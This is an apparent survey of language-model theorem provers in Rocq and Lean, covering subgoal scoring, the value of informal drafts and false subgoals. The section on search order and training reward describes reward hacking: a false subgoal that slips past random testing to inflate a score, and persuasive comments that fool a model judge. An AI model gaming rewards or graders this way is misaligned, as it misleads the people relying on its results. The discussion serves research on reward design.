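Quarry proves theorems about programs. Its automated prover, CoqHammer, works much like Sledgehammer in Isabelle. When CoqHammer fails on a goal, Quarry prompts GPT-5.2 for eight sketches and checks them in Rocq, with placeholders for the subgoals. It then tries to complete only the sketch with the best score. If that sketch fails, Quarry abandons the goal without trying the others, so a poor choice can leave the theorem unproved.

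To score a subgoal, Quarry first moves the assumptions out of the statement and into a list of hypotheses, as a human user would at the start of a proof. It takes 19 measurements of the result and nine of the original statement. They include the length of the goal, the number of hypotheses, and counts of quantifiers, logical connectives and comparison signs. The difficulty of a subgoal L is a weighted sum of these measurements,

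d(L) = θ₁φ₁(L) + … + θ₂₈φ₂₈(L) + β,

where the φ's are the measurements, the θ's are their weights and β is a constant. The score of a sketch is the difficulty of its hardest subgoal, and Quarry chooses the sketch with the lowest score.

Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from 200 goals in projects that do not appear in their tests. They had Quarry try every sketch of these goals and record which ones succeeded. Whenever one sketch of a goal succeeded and another failed, the two formed a training pair. If s⁺ is the score of the successful sketch and s⁻ that of the failed one, the pair adds

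max(0, μ − (s⁻ − s⁺))²

to the quantity that training minimizes, along with a penalty for large weights. A pair adds nothing once the failed sketch scores worse by at least the margin μ. Because only the difference between two scores matters, the score ranks sketches but does not give a probability of success.

One test theorem concerns a graph's maximum degree, the largest number of neighbours any vertex has. It states that if two vertices, x and v, both have the maximum degree and are not neighbours, then deleting x leaves the maximum degree unchanged. GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs, and Rocq rejected them all, although each had the right plan of proving separately that the new maximum degree is at most the old one and at least the old one. Quarry's sketch followed the same plan with four subgoals, whose difficulties were 0.12, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.51. Its score was 0.51, the highest of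 the four. A competing sketch scored 0.89 because one of its subgoals needed a complicated induction.

The choice of the maximum matters when a sketch has one hard subgoal among several easy ones. The following difficulties are invented.

| Sketch | Difficulties of the subgoals | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Sketch A scores better on maximum subgoal difficulty, and sketch B scores better on the mean. If each difficulty score were the probability that the prover fails on that subgoal, and failures were independent, A would succeed with probability 0.5³ = 12.5% and B with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 7.3%, so A would be the better choice. However, the maximum ignores the number of subgoals. A sketch with ten subgoals of difficulty 0.5 would also score 0.5, but under the same assumptions it would succeed only about 0.1%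 of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested Quarry on 100 theorems from varied Rocq projects (CoqGym100), 100 from a graph-theory project (Wigderson100) and 58 problems translated from the programming language Rust (TransBench58). The table gives the number of theorems proved. For the rows with the mean, the sum and the nine measurements, they re-sorted sketches from recorded runs so that new samples from the model would not affect the comparison.

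| Version of Quarry | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 | TransBench58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sketch per goal | 38 | 35 | 4 |
| Eight sketches, no ranking | 51 | 49 | 7 |
| Ranking by mean | 50 | 49 | 6 |
| Ranking by sum | 53 | 51 | 8 |
| Ranking by maximum, nine statement measurements only | 49 | 51 | 5 |
| Ranking by maximum, all 28 measurements | 55 | 52 | 9 |

Ranking by the maximum added nine theorems out of 258. Having eight sketches made a larger difference, probably because it raised the chance that at least one would pass Rocq's check. The main results come from single runs. In three runs with a cheaper model, the number of theorems proved varied by up to three on CoqGym100, so a gain of three or four on one benchmark could be due to chance. The gain is more convincing because it appears on all three benchmarks, and Quarry also made fewer language model calls with ranking than without.

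The full Quarry system proved 7 to 13 percentage points more of the problems than the strongest earlier prover in the comparison. Most of this lead comes from factors other than ranking, since Quarry was ahead on all three benchmarks without it.

Quarry does not unfold definitions when it scores a subgoal, so a short statement may look easy even if it refers to a definition that is hard to reason about. A short false subgoal may also look easy, because the measurements describe only the form of a statement and not whether it is true.

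### Predicting what a proof will cost

LEVER uses an AND-OR graph like LEAP's. It works on whichever partial proof it estimates will take the least work to finish, rather than going deeper into one branch at a time.

For each new subgoal in LEVER, a language model reads the statement and predicts its cost by choosing one of seven price bands, on a scale from about $0.016 to $0.512. The prompt contains 40 examples from earlier runs on 20 separate problems. LEVER adds up the predicted costs of the open subgoals in a decomposition and values a goal at the cost of its cheapest decomposition. It uses a sum, where Quarry uses a maximum, because every subgoal adds to the total cost it is estimating. Once LEVER has judged a goal false, it sets that goal's cost to infinity, which rules out any decomposition that needs the goal.

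LEVER also estimates what it would cost to prove a goal with a completely new decomposition. At first this estimate is the language model's prediction V₀. After k decompositions with costs v₁ to vₖ, it becomes V, where

log V = (n log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log vₖ) / (n + k).

The prediction counts as much as n decompositions. Jain and colleagues set n by comparing the prediction's usual error with the variation between decompositions of the same goal. Suppose n = 1, the model predicts $0.10, and the first decomposition costs $0.40. The new estimate is √(0.10 × 0.40) = $0.20. If a second decomposition also costs $0.40, the estimate rises to about $0.25. LEVER switches to a new decomposition only if its estimate is lower than the current one's by a set factor, because small differences are probably noise.

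Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with an agent from NearAI that keeps the whole proof in one conversation. Both used DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a budget of $3 per problem, on 80 moderately hard PutnamBench problems. LEVER solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95, and the agent solved 80.0% at $1.44. These costs are calculated as if the reduced price for repeated input applied equally often to both systems. At the prices actually charged, LEVER's saving falls from 34% to 16%, and the agent solves 86.3%.

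The comparison does not show how much the predictions contributed. Jain and colleagues attribute the savings to LEVER working on each subgoal in a separate, short conversation. LEVER read 17.9 million input tokens per problem, while the agent read 42.0 million. On one problem, LEVER rejected its first decomposition based on the predicted costs alone, before working on any subgoal, and then proved the theorem with a cheaper one. Jain and colleagues write that such cases are rare. LEVER also required a direct proof when the predicted cost was low, because the model tended to split even easy goals.

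### Scoring by a fixed formula

Goedel-Code-Prover also proves theorems about programs, but in Lean. Li and colleagues wanted a score cheap enough to compute for every sketch during both training and search. They define it as

S = v · r.

The factor v is 0 or 1. It is 1 only if Lean accepts the proof of the goal from the subgoals, the proof uses every subgoal, and quickcheck, which tests each subgoal on random inputs, finds no counterexample. In the experiments, quickcheck found a false subgoal in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark.

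The factor r measures how much simpler the subgoals are than the goal. Let d(G) be the number of logical and program operators in a statement G, such as "and", "for all" or a function that computes the length of a list. For subgoals L₁ to Lₖ,

r = max(0, 1 − D/d(G)), where D = T log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)).

D is a smoothed maximum. It is close to the operator count of the largest subgoal, but it also rises a little with the others, and T controls by how much. Unlike a plain maximum, it accounts for the number of subgoals.

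Li and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the one number in a list that occurs only once. The theorem about it has 18 operators, and a sketch splits it into subgoals with 7 and 8 operators. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and r is about 0.54. A sketch whose only subgoal is a copy of the theorem would have D = 18 and score 0. LEAP's loop on A5 would probably have scored 0 at its first step, since unfolding a definition usually makes a statement longer. But some good sketches would also score 0, because proofs by induction often need a subgoal that is stronger and longer than the theorem itself.

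The score predicted success well on Verina, a set of 189 program-verification tasks. A randomly chosen proved task had a better score than a randomly chosen unproved one about 90% of the time. However, this figure compares sketches of different tasks, and simple tasks may have both better scores and easier proofs. It therefore does not show how well the score picks the best of several sketches for the same task.

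Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 tasks across three benchmarks, compared with 23.8% for the best existing prover model tested. Li and colleagues note that the two did not have equal compute. When their model proved the subgoals, using its own decompositions instead of GPT-5.2-Pro's raised the score on Verina from 59.2% to 68.8%. Most of the model's training used examples from other models. Reinforcement learning, the stage that used S as a reward, added only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points at equal budgets, in a single training run.

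### Can language models judge formal proofs?

LEAP and Seed-Prover 1.5 rely on a language model's judgement, which is harder to test than a formula. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, measured how well language models distinguish correct Lean proofs from incorrect ones. Their benchmark has 250 pairs of proofs for miniF2F problems, with one correct and one incorrect proof in each. They produced the incorrect ones in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

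- a small change to a correct proof, such as the wrong hypothesis or type;
- comments that defend the faulty reasoning in an incorrect proof;
- Python code in place of a Lean proof;
- a typical mistake by a prover model, such as a misapplied tactic;
- a long and sophisticated-looking proof that is wrong.

In the pairwise test, a model compares two proofs and picks the better one. It gets credit only if it picks correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 59.8%. The best open model trained as a judge scored 44.4%, while the best prover model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, scored 24.4%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 9.4%, largely because it nearly always picked whichever proof came first. It was right on 94.9% of pairs when the correct proof came first and on 9.8% when the correct proof came second.

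Prover models therefore seem to be poor judges of proofs, even in the language they write best. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that training rewards these models for correct proofs but does not teach them to find errors. Models trained as judges have a different weakness. Several were right on over 90% of the pairs with Python code, which can be judged without understanding the proof, but most did badly on the long incorrect proofs. CompassJudger-14B scored 100% on the pairs with Python code and 2% on those with long incorrect proofs.

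These results only indirectly support using general-purpose models as reviewers. The benchmark tests complete proofs, which Lean can check, but a reviewer has to judge whether unproved subgoals are useful and feasible to prove. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote or altered the incorrect proofs, which may have affected its score. The best judge failed on about 40% of the pairs.

### Search order and training reward

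The harm from a wrong score depends on how the prover uses it. If the score only decides which sketch to try first, an error can make the prover waste compute on a bad sketch and fail to prove a true theorem. The error can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still checks the finished proof.

Poor scoring hurt both Quarry and LEVER. When Quarry ranked candidates using only the nine statement measurements, it proved fewer theorems on two benchmarks than it did with no ranking. Jain and colleagues also used LEVER to search for proofs that cite few theorems from outside their subject. At first they predicted that every open goal would need zero outside theorems. This made a new decomposition always look better than the current one, so LEVER kept starting over and its graphs grew huge. They fixed this by predicting four outside theorems for every open goal.

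If the score is a training reward, the model changes so as to get higher scores, and it learns any error that raises them. Goedel-Code-Prover's formula illustrates the danger, because it has a loophole. Consider a sketch with a single invented subgoal:

for every natural number n, n ≠ 1,000,003.

The subgoal is false only at n = 1,000,003, a number that random testing would almost never try. Since a false statement implies anything, a sketch could use the subgoal to prove any theorem, and Lean would accept the proof. If the subgoal counts as two operators, the sketch scores 1 − 2/18 ≈ 0.89 for the theorem about lists, well above the honest sketch's 0.54.

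During search, this sketch would waste the time spent trying to prove the subgoal. During training, it would earn a high reward, and because the same trick would work for nearly every theorem, a model could learn to write this sketch every time. The model would then stop proving true theorems, although it still wouldn't prove false ones. Goedel-Code-Prover avoided this and proved slightly more after reinforcement learning, so its gains in the score were at least partly real.

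When the reward comes from a language model, the model in training can learn to raise the judge's score without writing better sketches. The five kinds of incorrect proof in FormalRewardBench suggest ways this might happen. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly on only 52% of the pairs in which comments defended a faulty proof. A sketch model trained with such a judge could learn to write persuasive comments, or lemmas that look easier than they are. The other conditions in Seed-Prover 1.5's reward reduce this risk, but the grade is still a prediction.

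Search and training both select for errors in the score, because the sketch with the best score among many is often overrated. The effect is small when search chooses among eight sketches. It is larger in training, which selects over many thousands of sketches and keeps the result in the model's weights, where it affects every later theorem.

Process reward models have the same two uses. They are appealing in formal proof because Lean's verdict on a whole proof contains little information. Ulusan and colleagues point out that a proof that fails at its last step gets the same reward as one that was wrong from the start. A score for each subgoal would give credit for the parts that work.

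Quarry's difficulty score resembles a process reward model, since it is learned and rates each subgoal separately. But process reward models for ordinary mathematical text usually judge whether a step is correct. Lean has already checked that a sketch's subgoals imply the theorem, so Quarry's score has to estimate whether the prover can prove them. FormalRewardBench does not test such estimates, because its judges rate whole proofs.

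Sketches have an advantage as training data for such a model because no person has to label a subgoal that the prover proves. Lean's check confirms that the subgoal was true and that the prover could prove it. A failure is less informative, since the subgoal may be false or may only need more time. Quarry's weights therefore depend on what CoqHammer could prove within its time limit, and a stronger prover would need new weights.

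## When does informal reasoning help a formal prover, and when does it not?

Most of the provers described so far write a draft before they write any Lean. Drafts cost tokens and time, and some provers do well without them. A draft can contribute up to four things to a formal proof. For the claim that n² + n is even, they would be:

- the key idea, which is to factor the expression as n(n + 1);
- the order of the steps, with the factoring first;
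- the choice of lemmas, here that a product of two consecutive numbers is even;
- diversity between attempts, since a second draft might treat even and odd n separately.

Experiments rarely separate these contributions. Removing the draft removes all four, and giving a model a finished proof supplies the first three together. The 2022 DSP experiments nearly isolated diversity, because many drafts with one sketch each worked better than several sketches of the same draft. Some newer experiments nearly isolate the choice of lemmas. The order of the steps is harder to isolate because a list of lemmas usually implies it.

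### A correct proof compared with error messages

The most direct negative result comes from Kung and colleagues. In 2026 they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write complete Lean proofs for Lean-IMO-Bench in one go, first from the formal statement alone and then with a correct informal proof added. The model had 128 attempts at each problem.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@128, statement only | 20.0% | 3.3% |
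| Pass@128, with a correct informal proof | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Average success per attempt, statement only | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Average success per attempt, with a correct informal proof | 4.6% | 0.8% |

Each set has 30 problems, so the model solved six Basic problems and one Advanced problem either way. If the same Advanced problem accounts for all the successes in the last column, the model's success rate on it rose from about 6% (0.2% × 30) to about 24%. The informal proof would then have helped a lot on the one problem that the model could already sometimes prove in Lean, and not at all on the other 29.

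Kung and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is writing valid Lean, not mathematical reasoning. They argue this partly because models can already solve these problems informally, but the informal scores they cite are for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which proved 55.2% of the Basic set and only 17.6% of the Advanced set. Their experiment is better evidence. On the Basic set, Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had little need for informal proofs it could find itself. On the Advanced set, it probably couldn't have found many of the proofs, and being given them still didn't increase the number of problems it solved. "Writing valid Lean" here includes working out the steps that an informal proof leaves to the reader.

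In a second experiment on the Basic set, the model wrote one proof and could revise it up to 20 times using Lean's error messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36.6% of the problems this way, or eleven instead of six, with at most 21 versions of each proof instead of 128. An error message locates a mistake in the model's Lean code, such as a wrong theorem name or a mismatched type, and an informal proof contains no such information. The messages may not explain the whole gain, because the part of LEAP that Kung and colleagues tested also writes an informal proof and searches Mathlib.

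The prover model Goedel-Prover-V2-32B did not benefit from revision. It solved 10.0% of the problems with 128 separate attempts and 6.6% with one attempt and 20 revisions, a difference of one problem. Kung and colleagues suggest that interpreting errors and revising a proof over many rounds are different skills from writing Lean, and that general-purpose models are better at them.

A simple calculation shows why a draft may be useless in the first setting and valuable in the second. Suppose a model finds a sound argument with probability a and then writes correct Lean for it with probability b, so its chance of success is ab. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.02, a perfect draft raises the chance from 1% to 2%, which is hardly noticeable. If error messages raise b to 0.6, the same draft raises the chance from 30% to 60%. Numina-Lean-Agent's results are consistent with this. The agent could always use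 Lean's feedback, and its informal prover raised its score on Putnam 2025 from four problems to eleven.

### The same theorem with a draft or with a sketch

Cao, Qiu and colleagues, in *Live Lean Triathlon*, compared drafts and sketches directly. Their benchmark, from Project Numina, has 110 theorems in Lean, from undergraduate to research level, and 93 of them come from Wikipedia. An agent can receive a theorem in three forms:

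- the bare formal statement;
- the statement with a sketch;
- the statement with a draft, a detailed informal proof divided into lemmas, which the benchmark calls a blueprint.

The researchers tested an updated version of Numina-Lean-Agent with three models on 20 of the theorems, chosen to vary in difficulty, length and the amount of relevant material in Mathlib. With Claude Opus 4.7, the agent solved 8 of the 20 from the bare statement, 14 with a sketch and 14 with a draft. It reached 14 much sooner with the sketch than with the draft, which also cost substantially more. Cao, Qiu and colleagues explain that with a sketch, the agent doesn't have to translate the lemmas into Lean.

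The draft and the sketch led to the same score, so the explanations in the draft did not lead to more solved problems. The useful part was probably the choice of lemmas, which the two had in common. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of lemma choice, because a well-chosen list of lemmas also conveys most of the idea.

The results with DeepSeek V4 Pro were quite different, because neither a draft nor a sketch increased its final score. With either one, it solved about as many theorems as Claude, more cheaply but more slowly. From the bare statement, it eventually solved more than Claude had with a sketch, so at least 15 of the 20. Cao, Qiu and colleagues observed that Claude tended to give up early on complicated proofs or after repeated errors, while DeepSeek kept searching. The help may therefore have improved Claude's score partly by keeping it from giving up, rather than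 by supplying mathematics it could not have worked out. The third model, the smaller Leanstral, solved very few theorems in any form, though it filled some individual gaps.

The comparison has other weaknesses besides its size. The published prompt lets the agent call an informal prover and ask Gemini for advice, so even the agent given only the bare statement may have obtained a draft by requesting one. The drafts in the benchmark were also unusually easy to formalize. The researchers first had an agent try to formalize each one, and when it failed because of a gap or ambiguity in the text, they rewrote the text or split the argument into smaller lemmas.

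Six of the 20 Lean files have at most 32 lines of code, so their sketches can't have contained many lemmas. The other 14 files are longer, and Claude solved 14 theorems with a sketch. These may be the same 14 theorems, in which case the sketches worked wherever they could include more than a few lemmas, but the paper reports only totals.

### Special cases and auxiliary facts

A sketch requires a plan for the whole proof, and sometimes a model has none. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the informal model propose lemmas before it has such a plan. Some are ordinary subgoals. Others are special cases of the theorem, or facts that follow from its assumptions and might be useful. To prove that n² + an is even for every odd a, for example, the model could first consider the cases n² + n and n² + 3n. Neither has to appear in the final proof, but they may suggest how to handle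 the general case.

Prover Agent, first released in 2025, uses an informal reasoning model with 8 billion parameters and a prover model of similar size. It works in four stages:

1. The informal model writes drafts, and the prover model makes up to 50 attempts at a Lean proof based on them.
2. If all 50 fail, Prover Agent takes the attempt with the fewest Lean errors and revises it up to 50 times.
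3. If this fails too, the informal model proposes three lemmas. A third model states them in Lean, and the prover gets 20 attempts at each.
4. The prover returns to the theorem with the proved lemmas in its prompt, for up to 100 more attempts and revisions.

The maximum is therefore 50 + 50 + 60 + 100 = 260 attempts. Prover Agent drops lemmas it cannot prove, because the theorem does not depend on any particular one.

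The table shows the scores on the miniF2F test set with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B as the prover model.

| Method | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Prover model alone | 64 | 83.3% |
| Prover model alone | 256 | 85.2% |
| With drafts | 50 | 84.4% |
| With drafts and revision | 100 | 85.7% |
| With drafts, revision and lemmas | 260 | 86.5% |

Drafts helped most when attempts were few, raising the score from 60.8% to 64.3% with a single attempt but by about one percentage point with 50 or more. The lemmas added 0.8 points, or two problems, and also added two problems when Baba and colleagues used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B instead. Revision had stopped producing new proofs by then, so more of it would probably not have found these. On PutnamBench, the lemma stage raised the number of solved problems from 20 to 25 out of 659, while the prover model alone solved 22 with slightly more attempts. The paper's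 headline score on miniF2F, 88.1%, comes from dividing the attempts between the two prover models.

The scores don't separate special cases from ordinary subgoals, so the evidence that special cases help comes mainly from one example. Prover Agent failed to prove a theorem directly, then proposed the case n = 3 as a lemma. With this lemma in its prompt, the prover model considered n = 3, soon turned to induction and completed the proof. Without the lemma, it tried several approaches, turned to induction late and never worked out the details.

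Baba and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for exploring in this way. They assume that a problem has one correct strategy and that the model succeeds with probability at least r once it has chosen that strategy. Let H₀ be the entropy of the model's initial choice, a measure of its uncertainty, and let I be the information about the right strategy that the lemmas provide. The model's expected chance of success is then at least

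r · exp(−H₀ + I).

If there are eight equally likely strategies, H₀ = log 8, and the bound without any lemmas is r/8. If a special case rules out half the strategies, I = log 2 and the bound doubles to r/4. The formula also applies to a draft, an error message, or anything else in the prompt that helps identify the strategy. However, it assumes that the model draws the right conclusions from what it reads, which real models often fail to do.

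### Informal reasoning inside the prover model

Some prover models have no separate drafting stage. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as first reasoning at length in ordinary language and then writing the formal proof in the same output. No second model has to interpret a draft, and reinforcement learning on the finished proofs can also improve the reasoning.

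Informal reasoning works well on competition problems. In figures that Baba and colleagues collected, the 72-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover-Preview solved 52.9% of the miniF2F test set with one attempt and 77.9% with 1,024. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 75.6% with 32 attempts. STP, a model of the same size that writes Lean without long reasoning, solved 67.6% with 25,600 attempts.

FormalML tests a different task, filling gaps in proofs whose structure a human expert has already chosen. Yang and colleagues took expert-written Lean proofs about optimization and probability, which underlie machine learning theory. Experts usually put one reasoning step on each line, so the researchers wrote a Lean tactic that records the hypotheses and goal before and after a line and turns the change into a separate theorem. This gave them 4,937 gaps. The original proofs for about four fifths of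 the gaps are one line long, and the rest are three or five lines long.

| Prover | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| STP | 27.0% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without reasoning | 16.9% | 62.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 20.2% | 49.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B | 15.4% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, with reasoning | 18.4% | 39.5% |

The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on miniF2F. A combination of six of Lean's automatic tactics, which use no language model, filled 48.7% of the gaps, more than Kimina-Prover or DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with reasoning filled in 32 attempts. Yang and colleagues suggest that models trained on hard competition problems overthink short, routine steps. An expert has already supplied the plan, so informal reasoning can add little.

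The two rows for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are the most informative, because they compare the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score slightly with one attempt but lowered it by more than 22 points with 32. Since the average success per attempt was about the same, the successes with reasoning must have been concentrated on fewer problems. Reasoning in ordinary language seems to have made the model's attempts at the same problem more likely to have the same result. In an extreme case, a model that averages 18% could solve the same 18% of problems every time, so 32 attempts would be no better than one, whereas a model with an 18% chance on every problem would solve almost all of them within 32 attempts.

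FormalML also tests whether it helps to tell a prover which library theorems to use. Yang and colleagues listed theorems in the prompt for the 1,547 gaps whose proofs cite specific ones, and allowed 32 attempts. With exactly the theorems needed, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning solved 71.9% of these gaps, up from 58.4%. It still solved 65.8% when the needed theorems were mixed into a list of 20. The first version of Goedel-Prover improved from 39.0% to 50.1% with the exact list but solved only 39.5% with the longer one, so the irrelevant theorems removed nearly all the benefit. Kimina-Prover-Preview hardly changed with either list. Knowing which theorems to use can help a lot even when the plan is already fixed, but only some models benefit.

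### Formal search without a draft

The strongest evidence that a prover can do without informal drafts is AlphaProof's silver-medal result at the 2024 IMO. AlphaProof searches for a proof through formal steps, with no informal proof to follow. It clearly found difficult ideas this way, but the search took a great deal of computation.

AlphaProof's success does not show whether an informal draft would have reduced the compute its search needed. A fair test would give the same search model the same compute with and without drafts. Later systems, including Aristotle and DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, have combined formal search with informal planning.

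### When a draft is worth writing

A draft is most useful when a problem needs an idea that the prover is unlikely to find by itself. Prover Agent, using DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved 82.5% of the 80 olympiad and similar competition problems in the miniF2F test set, while the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover solved 73.8% alone with 8,192 attempts. Prover Agent had already reached 78.8% after 50 attempts with drafts, before any revision or lemmas. On the 130 more routine problems from the MATH dataset, the larger model did better, solving 98.5% to Prover Agent's 86.2%.

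Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with MechMath on the first four problems of Putnam 2025. MechMath could not prove A2 without a draft. A1 was very easy for it, so the draft only added to the cost. They therefore had MechMath try a quick formal proof first and write a draft only if that failed.

The prover must also be able to turn the idea into Lean. Drafts helped Numina-Lean-Agent, which could correct its code, but they did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro when it had to write the whole proof in one go.

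Some models make poor use of informal text. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tested provers on 298 formal problems from 13 areas of undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Hints in ordinary language improved the results of general-purpose models but could make prover models worse. This does not happen with every prover model, since drafts produced small gains in Prover Agent, but a better draft may not always help the model that writes the Lean.

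A draft can also be redundant because the model that writes the sketch already plans well, as DeepSeek-V3 did in DSP+.

The argument in the draft also has to suit the proof assistant. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) points out that some problems have simpler proofs in Lean than in ordinary language. To show that no natural number n below 100 satisfies n² = 7n + 9, a person would probably use the quadratic formula and note that 85 is not a perfect square. In Lean, it is easier to check all 100 values. For problems with a small range like this, the model in that paper is instructed to ignore the informal proof and check every case.

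When a prover makes many attempts, it also matters whether the drafts differ, as the 1959 IMO problem showed in the DSP experiments.

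## What happens to errors in the informal plan and in the subgoals?

Models make mistakes when they write drafts and when they turn drafts into sketches. The kernel stops these mistakes from producing a false proof, but they can still waste compute, and they waste less if the prover finds them early.

### A false claim in a valid sketch

Consider again the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for real a. The correct draft completes the square and obtains 28(a − 5/28)² = 28a² − 10a + 25/28. Suppose a model makes a slip in the arithmetic and writes 1/2 instead of 25/28. The argument still reads well, because a square is never negative and 1/2 is less than 1. In Lean, the sketch could look like this:

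```lean
theorem ten_a_le (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 / 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Lean accepts the sketch with its usual warning about `sorry`, because h would imply the theorem. But h is false, so every attempt to prove it for all a is wasted. The right side is negative for every a between about 0.06 and 0.30 (at a = 5/28, it is about −0.39).

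A prover has several chances to avoid this waste. A check of the draft might find the wrong constant, or the model that writes the sketch might recalculate it and write 25/28, which would make the mistake harmless. Otherwise the prover starts work on h. Seed-Prover 1.5 allows each lemma up to nine rounds of 64,000 tokens. With the same limit, a prover that could only prove statements, not disprove them, might use 576,000 tokens on h. Splitting h into smaller subgoals would not help, because true subgoals cannot imply a false claim, so at least one of the new subgoals would also be false.

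A false subgoal can also make later subgoals look proved, because their proofs may use it before the prover has tried to prove it. If h is a separate lemma about all real a, a prover can apply it at a = 5/28, derive a contradiction and use that to prove any later lemma. Lean would accept the later proof, but it would be worthless because h has no proof.

### Fifty drafts checked by hand

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues examined how errors in drafts affected DSP. They sampled and read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to verified proofs, each for a different problem. They found that 29 were correct, 16 had a clearly wrong step, and 5 were nonsense that only rephrased the conclusion.

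For 13 of the 21 faulty drafts, the sketch used little of the draft, and the automated prover found a proof by itself. For the other eight, Codex corrected the argument as it wrote the sketch, either by leaving out the wrong step or by stating a correct version of it.

A verified proof therefore does not certify its draft, because the kernel checks only the formal proof against the formal statement. In this sample, 42% of the drafts whose formal proofs passed were wrong. Informal reasoning that is paired with verified proofs in training data, such as the examples used to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2, may also be wrong, since Lean checked only the proofs.

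Jiang and colleagues also tried to identify the correct drafts automatically. They removed every problem that the automated prover could solve without a sketch, because success on those problems is no evidence that the draft is correct. Of the 27 drafts that remained, six had small errors and 21 were correct, a precision of 77.8% compared with 58% before filtering. The filter kept 21 of the 29 correct drafts, a recall of 72.4%.

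The sample is too small to establish how good the filter is. A 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 59% to 89%, so the real improvement could be large or close to zero. The sample also contains only drafts that led to proofs, so it can't be used to estimate how often a faulty draft prevents one.

Some later provers give the model less freedom to ignore a bad draft. In MechMath, Qiu and colleagues instruct the model to follow the draft "unconditionally" when it first writes the Lean proof. A mistake in the draft is then more likely to reach the Lean code, so MechMath's repeated checks of the draft matter more. Because these checks can also be wrong, the model may reject a criticism when it revises a draft, keeping the step and adding an explanation.

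### What can be wrong with a subgoal

Some subgoals are false because the plan is wrong. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 1971 Putnam competition. The problem assumes that nᶜ is an integer for every positive integer n and asks for a proof that c is a nonnegative integer. Goedel-Architect's plan used a lemma claiming that every nondecreasing, integer-valued function f with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) for all m and n is a power function, n ↦ nᵏ. The function that is always 0 is a counterexample, because a power function equals 1 at n = 1. Goedel-Architect repaired the lemma by adding the hypothesis f(1) = 1.

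A subgoal that is true in the sketch can also become false if a model drops a hypothesis when copying it into a separate lemma, as sometimes happens in HILBERT. The plan is still sound, so only the copy needs correcting. MechMath therefore extracts the subgoal again when a hypothesis is missing, but returns to the whole proof when the claim itself is false.

Other subgoals are true but too weak to be useful. If the sketch claimed 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 2, `linarith` could not derive the theorem and Lean would reject the sketch immediately. Lean can catch this only if the sketch contains the derivation. Goedel-Architect's initial plan leaves even the proof of the main theorem as a placeholder and lists the lemmas that the proof may use, so a lemma that is too weak can go unnoticed until the prover tries to derive something from it.

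Induction can fail in a similar way. In one MechMath run, the theorem was that every natural number with remainder 3 on division by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder. In the first proof, the induction hypothesis did not apply to the smaller number left after dividing by a prime factor. Filling gaps in that proof would not have fixed this. MechMath started again with a stronger claim, about every m ≤ n instead of n alone. The only remaining gap was a small one, showing that a certain factor was positive.

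Finally, a claim that looks correct on paper may be false in Lean because Lean's functions must return a value for every input. Where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined, Lean's library assigns it a default value, often called a junk value. *Seed-Prover 1.5* includes a reference list of these values, some of which are shown below.

| Expression | Value in Lean | A claim that fails as a result |
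|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3 in the natural numbers | 0 | (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b |
| 1/0 | 0 | x · (1/x) = 1 for all real x |
| √(−1) in the real numbers | 0 | (√x)² = x for all real x |
| A divergent infinite sum | 0 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … > 1 |

A mathematician would normally assume an unstated condition in each of the first three claims, such as x ≠ 0, but that condition must be stated explicitly in Lean. The last claim is acceptable on paper, where the sum is infinite, but in Lean it becomes 0 > 1.

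Ordinary library definitions can cause similar errors. For a problem from the 1989 Putnam competition, Goedel-Architect's plan claimed that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its list of binary digits. Lean's library lists digits starting with the units, so the zero belongs at the beginning. The prover found that the claim fails for n = 5.

### How often are subgoals false?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 differ widely, partly because they count different things. Qiu and colleagues report how many of MechMath's subgoals failed its checks. In the table, extraction errors are faulty copies, such as ones that omit a hypothesis. Logic errors are claims that are false or don't follow from their hypotheses.

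| Benchmark | Logic errors | Extraction errors | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 1.23% | 0.00% | 0.41% |
| ProverBench | 7.05% | 1.92% | 5.13% |
| Putnam 2025 | 1.22% | 3.05% | 0.61% |
| IMO 2025 | 1.49% | 4.85% | 5.60% |

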